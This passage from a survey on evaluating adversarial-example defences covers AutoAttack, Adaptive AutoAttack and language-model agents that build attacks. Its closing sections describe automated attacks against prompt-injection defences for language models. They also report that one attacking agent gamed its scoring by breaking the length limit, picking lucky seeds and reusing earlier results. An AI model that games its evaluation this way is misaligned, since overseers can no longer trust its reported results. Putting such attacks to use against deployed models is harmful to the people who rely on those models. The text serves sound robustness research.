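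The conclusion would also fail if the robustness came from something that accompanies realism. Across several diffusion purifiers, Liu and Wei found no consistent relationship between robustness and how closely the purified images as a group resembled natural ones. They measured resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is also a common measure of realism in compression. How strongly a purifier drew similar images together did predict robustness. Comparing equally realistic compressors that differ in how strongly they do this would show which property matters. The conclusion might also not hold for diffusion-based compressors, the most realistic kind, which Räber and colleagues lacked the resources to test.

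### Adding a purifier to a robust classifier

Purifiers seem not to help a classifier that is already robust, and may harm it. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network. Nie and colleagues reported a gain from combining DiffPure with adversarial training, but they measured it with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim attacked a similar combination with better gradients, and one adversarially trained classifier kept 69.03% accuracy on its own but only 58.24% with purification. Räber and colleagues added high-realism CRDR to eleven leading models from RobustBench, and accuracy under attack fell for all of them. The best model's accuracy dropped from 70.66% to 66.76% at 4/255.

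Thermometer encoding and ME-Net also made adversarially trained networks less robust, probably because the attack used in training was too weak. That explanation does not apply here, because these classifiers were trained without a purifier. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may remove details the robust classifiers rely on, or that those classifiers perform poorly on images unlike their training data. They did not test either explanation, but both fit the 1.4 to 2.7 point drop in clean accuracy across the eleven models.

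## Automating the search for the part to attack

In the cases so far, people found the decisive part of a defence by reading code, forming a guess and testing it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on every defence. But they also reported needing no new techniques, since the tools for a proper evaluation were already well known. If so, a program could try many combinations of these tools on each defence and keep whatever works. Researchers have since tried to automate the work with a search program, published in 2021, and with language-model agents, from 2025.

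### What a fixed set of attacks can do

AutoAttack, which supplies the standard scores on RobustBench, is automatic but not adaptive. It runs the same four attacks on every model, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a version of PGD that halves its step size depending on how the loss develops;
- APGD with a loss based on logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
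- Square, a random search that needs no gradients.

The logit-based loss is

$$L=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The huge logits that defeated cross-entropy in defensive distillation therefore do much less harm. But AutoAttack has no way to leave out a layer that blocks the gradient, or to try a different loss when these two fail.

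### Trying every layer

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) noticed that published adaptive attacks are built from the same kinds of components. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches over combinations of attack algorithms, loss functions and changes to the network.

It begins by looking for an obstacle. The tool treats the defended model as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a convolution or a JPEG step, and each edge carries data from one operation to the next. It has the model's full implementation but no description of the defence, so it has no information about which operations the designers added. It therefore tests them all:

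1. At each position that allows BPDA, the tool tries three stand-ins for the backward pass: the identity, a single 1-by-1 convolution, and two convolutions with a ReLU between them. It trains the convolutions to imitate the real operation.
2. It then tries removing each operation whose input and output have the same size, whatever that operation does.
3. To judge each change, it runs APGD with cross-entropy on the altered copy and tests the resulting images on the complete model. It keeps the copy whose images fool the complete model most often.

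The size rule ensures that the network still runs after the removal. A JPEG step turns an image into another image of the same size, so the tool can remove it and connect the operations on either side. It could also remove the sigmoids and the logarithm that hid the gradient in the error-correcting codes, because both act on each number separately. CrossMax would be harder to remove, because it reduces a table of scores, with one row for each layer of the network, to a single row. The people who attacked it had to replace it with a mean.

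In a trial removal, Adaptive AutoAttack removes an operation only from the attacker's copy of the model and always measures accuracy on the complete defence, whereas an ablation measures the accuracy of the reduced model. If the attack then succeeds more often, the operation was obstructing it. If the operation contributes to robustness, images made without it will usually fail to fool the complete defence, and the tool will keep the operation in the attacker's copy. The tool kept random rotation for two models that use it, presumably because perturbations fitted to upright images didn't survive being rotated.

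### Searching for the attack

After selecting the altered copy, the tool searches for an attack to run on it. It can use any of eight algorithms, some long since replaced by better ones, with a choice of several losses and a wide range of settings.

Testing every combination on all 10,000 test images would take far too long, so the tool samples 64 combinations, using the results so far to pick the next one, and tries each on 100 images. It keeps the best 16 and tests them on 200 images, then keeps the best four and tests them on 400. This takes 11,200 single-image attacks, compared with 640,000 for testing all 64 combinations on the full set. The tool then repeats the search on the images on which the winning attack failed, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

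Yao and colleagues tested Adaptive AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models and compared it with AutoAttack, which they extended with BPDA to handle non-differentiable defences. On ten of the models, Adaptive AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more of the images. On the other fourteen, its attacks were about as strong and typically twice as fast.

In one case the tool identified the decisive part almost by itself. Yao and colleagues had added JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid to JEM, the energy-based classifier. The reverse sigmoid is a layer that distorts the output scores and was originally a defence against people who try to copy a model. AutoAttack left 5.15% accuracy on the bare classifier and 15.27% with the two components, so they seemed to add about ten points. Adaptive AutoAttack removed both from its copy of the defence, and the resulting attack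 left 5.24% accuracy on the complete defence. Under the best attack on each version, the two components together add 0.09 points.

Yao and colleagues attribute most of that drop to removing the reverse sigmoid. In a separate test, they ran 50 steps of APGD with different stand-ins for the JPEG step, apparently with the reverse sigmoid still in place. Accuracy never fell below 84%. An evaluator who suspected only the JPEG compression might have concluded that the model was highly robust.

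The choice of stand-in mattered more for thermometer encoding. With a budget of 4/255, the same 50-step attack left 18.5% accuracy with the identity, 8.9% with the single convolution and 3.7% with the two convolutions. Yao and colleagues suggest that the two convolutions worked best because that network has a ReLU, which makes it non-linear like the encoding. For JPEG compression the identity was best, and they think the learned stand-ins may have overfitted their limited training data. Learned stand-ins had also done worse than the identity against BaRT. It is hard to predict which stand-in will suit a given component, but a program can easily try all three.

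Much of the tool's advantage came from ordinary tuning. In a test with four older attacks on nine models, choosing the settings automatically lowered accuracy by an average of 5.5 points more than the best of the four attacks did at default settings. The winning attacks typically took more and larger steps than the defaults. Across all 24 models, the tool chose cross-entropy less often than losses based on the gap between classes, which is a reason not to rely on cross-entropy alone.

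Five of the models were adversarially trained networks from near the top of RobustBench. The two tools differed by at most 0.08 points on these networks, which have no added component to remove. Yao and colleagues note that the attacks they found for these models were all variations of APGD, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated methods.

### Consistent results that were badly wrong

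The two largest gains took extra computation. One was on an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all, the activation that makes a network's output jump erratically. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy. Adaptive AutoAttack did little better within its normal limit for this network of one second per image for each attack, leaving 62.62%, 62.31% and 63.56% in three independent runs.

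With a limit of 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The successful attack was NES, which estimates gradients from random samples around the image, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done. Its settings allow 8,000 to 320,000 samples per image. NES was already among the tool's options, but it probably ran out of time in the shorter runs. Getting nearly the same answer from repeated searches is therefore poor evidence that the search has found the best attack. The longer version took about 64 hours on one graphics processor, including the search, while AutoAttack had taken less than three hours.

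### Comparison with attacks made by hand

Yao and colleagues compared their tool with human-designed attacks on three defences. The table gives each defence's accuracy under each attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 for the first defence and 8/255 for the other two. The first defence trains a classifier so that its confidence helps to reveal perturbed images, and the last is the detector that combines a noise check with a step check.

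| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Best attack made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The handmade attacks were stronger in every row. However, the tool beat the handmade attack on the first defence when Yao and colleagues let it build a sequence of eight attacks instead of three, reducing accuracy to 26.87%. Its solution included a loss that closely resembled the one the defence's designers had used in their own attack.

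For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues withheld NES, the attack already known to work, to test whether the tool could succeed without it. The tool selected Square, another attack that needs no gradients. Against the detector, it selected a relatively weak version of PGD. None of the tool's attacks accounted for the detector, but the weak one didn't make the classifier overconfident, so the detector accepted more of its images. The tool could not have found the binary search that Tramèr and colleagues had used, because that search was not among its building blocks.

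These results suggest that "cannot be automated" is too strong. Even AutoAttack, which is not adapted to any defence, would have revealed most of the weakness in k-winners-take-all. An evaluator can often use a standard program to find out whether a defence fails, even if an expert could lower the defence's accuracy by a few more points.

The claim is better supported where an attack depends on understanding what the defence computes. To break the generative classifier on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues had to notice that only one of its four score terms separated the classes. Adaptive AutoAttack probably could not have done this, because its losses use only the final class scores and it can remove layers but not single terms of a sum. Yao and colleagues accept that their search space is incomplete and expect experts to keep designing new kinds of attack.

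### Language models as evaluators

A language-model agent can read files, run code and respond to the results, so it can study a defence's code and write a new attack without being restricted to a list of building blocks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well agents do this. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and 24 more from a self-study course whose versions of known defences are written to be easy to read. The agent can use the defence's code and paper, and has to return altered versions of 1,000 images within a stated budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

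When Carlini and colleagues only asked for a working attack, the models broke no defences, even with eight attempts at each. With up to 30 rounds of debugging, no model broke more than three. Carlini and colleagues then divided the work into four stages, in the order a human evaluator would follow. The table shows how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the study's best model on the research code, got with the 51 implementations.

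| Stage | Completed | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence as one function from image to class probabilities | 31 | 20 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 | 9 |
| Fool it with a single gradient step | 13 | 9 |
| Extend this to an attack with many steps | 11 | 2 |

Deciding whether the agent had completed an intermediate stage took some judgement, but the final count of 11 did not.

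The agent failed on more defences at the first step than at any later one. Many of them process the image in ordinary Python code, which the agent had to rewrite as operations on tensors, the arrays that machine-learning libraries can differentiate. This rewriting is already part of making a component differentiable. Of the 31 defences the agent could run, it failed on 20, in 18 cases because it lacked a useful gradient. Nine of those 18 had a component that it could not make differentiable. For the other nine, it produced a gradient that did not lead to adversarial examples.

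In one case the agent gave a non-differentiable operation a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran without errors, but the gradient was useless for an attack. Carlini and colleagues also found that when an attack with many steps failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never identified the right fix. The agents were therefore weakest at finding the component that blocks the attack and choosing a substitute for it, which was most of the work when people built attacks by hand.

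Newer models soon did better. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the course exercises. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. The gap was still wide, so success on the tidy course exercises was a poor guide to performance on real research code.

Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores do not measure what agents can do now. The newest model listed in the benchmark's public archive of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

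### When an agent fails to break a defence

Agents often fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Sixteen of the 51 research implementations used TensorFlow 1, an old machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 implementations, or 31%.

The agents also failed on defences that people had already broken. Their best attack on the error-correcting codes left 62.9% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to less than 5%. On *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken completely, the best agent lowered accuracy only from 49.1% to 36.4%. The implementations and settings may differ, but these gaps are so large that the agents' failures are not evidence of robustness.

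Other defences may have survived because they are robust. The benchmark includes an adversarially trained network by Wu and colleagues with 85.9% clean accuracy, so an agent succeeds only if it brings accuracy below 43%. The lowest any agent reached was 61.1%. Adaptive AutoAttack reduced another network from the same paper to 60.01% accuracy, so probably no attack can reach the 43% target. Several other entries are also adversarially trained, and even a perfect agent would probably not break all 51.

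An evaluator cannot distinguish these cases from the final accuracy alone. The stage at which the agent stopped is more informative, since a defence that the agent never managed to run has not been tested. If an attack runs but fails, the evaluator could apply the binarization test to it. If the attack misses the planted example, the agent's result should not count in the defence's favour.

Carlini and colleagues warn that some of their implementations may be simplified or use poor settings, so an agent that breaks one has not necessarily broken the defence as published.

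### Did the agents already know the attacks?

Some of these defences had published attacks years before the benchmark appeared, and the models may have seen those attacks in training. A model could then reproduce a known attack without working out which component matters. For instance, one agent reduced a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%, but the method for breaking that defence had been public since 2020.

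Carlini and colleagues doubt that the models' memory of published attacks affected the results much, partly because the success rates were so low. That is a weak reason, since the models could have remembered the attacks behind the few successes. Their better reason is that giving the agents the published attack papers to read hardly improved the success rate. If a model cannot use an attack it has just read, a vague memory of the same attack is unlikely to help much. The failures on the error-correcting codes and the detector also suggest that memory had little effect.

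This argument applies only to such weak models. A more capable model could use a published attack from its training or an internet search, so a high score on these 51 implementations would be hard to interpret. Testing agents on defences that appeared after their training would avoid this problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding new defences to the benchmark as researchers publish them.

### Newer agents and defences for language models

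More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models, in which the attacker alters text instead of pixels. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote, tested and revised algorithms in a loop. Their best algorithms, developed on other models, succeeded every time against a model trained to resist instructions hidden in its input. The best published algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

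Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning published methods, and truly new ideas were rare. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one published algorithm instead of the whole library, it did far worse, even with internet access. Recombining known methods resembles Adaptive AutoAttack, except that an agent can write combinations that nobody has listed in advance. The result also supports the view that thoroughly combining known tools is enough for many attacks. But the agents were improving a general search method, and the model they attacked relied on its training for protection, so the experiment didn't test whether they could find the decisive component in a defence with several components.

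It did reveal a risk in letting agents evaluate defences. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to exploit the scoring. It made the added text longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started each run from the previous best result. Its training score improved, but the attack did no better on new cases. An attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" had exceeded its perturbation budget by accident, and an agent rewarded for low accuracy could easily make the same error and keep it. Separate code that the agent cannot change should check the budget and test every image on the complete defence.

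*Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least withstand automated attacks of this kind. They are a harder test than fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran automated adaptive attacks on ten defences against instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read. Five of these defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of the five.

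Withstanding an automated attack is much weaker evidence than failing against one. *APEX* (2026), another defence for AI agents, tried *AutoDojo*'s attacks with a different language model and found them hardly more successful than the original fixed ones. It left them out of its main adaptive tests because they put little extra pressure on the defence, rather than presenting the result as a sign of robustness. It also said that a broader evaluation would need other attack strategies.
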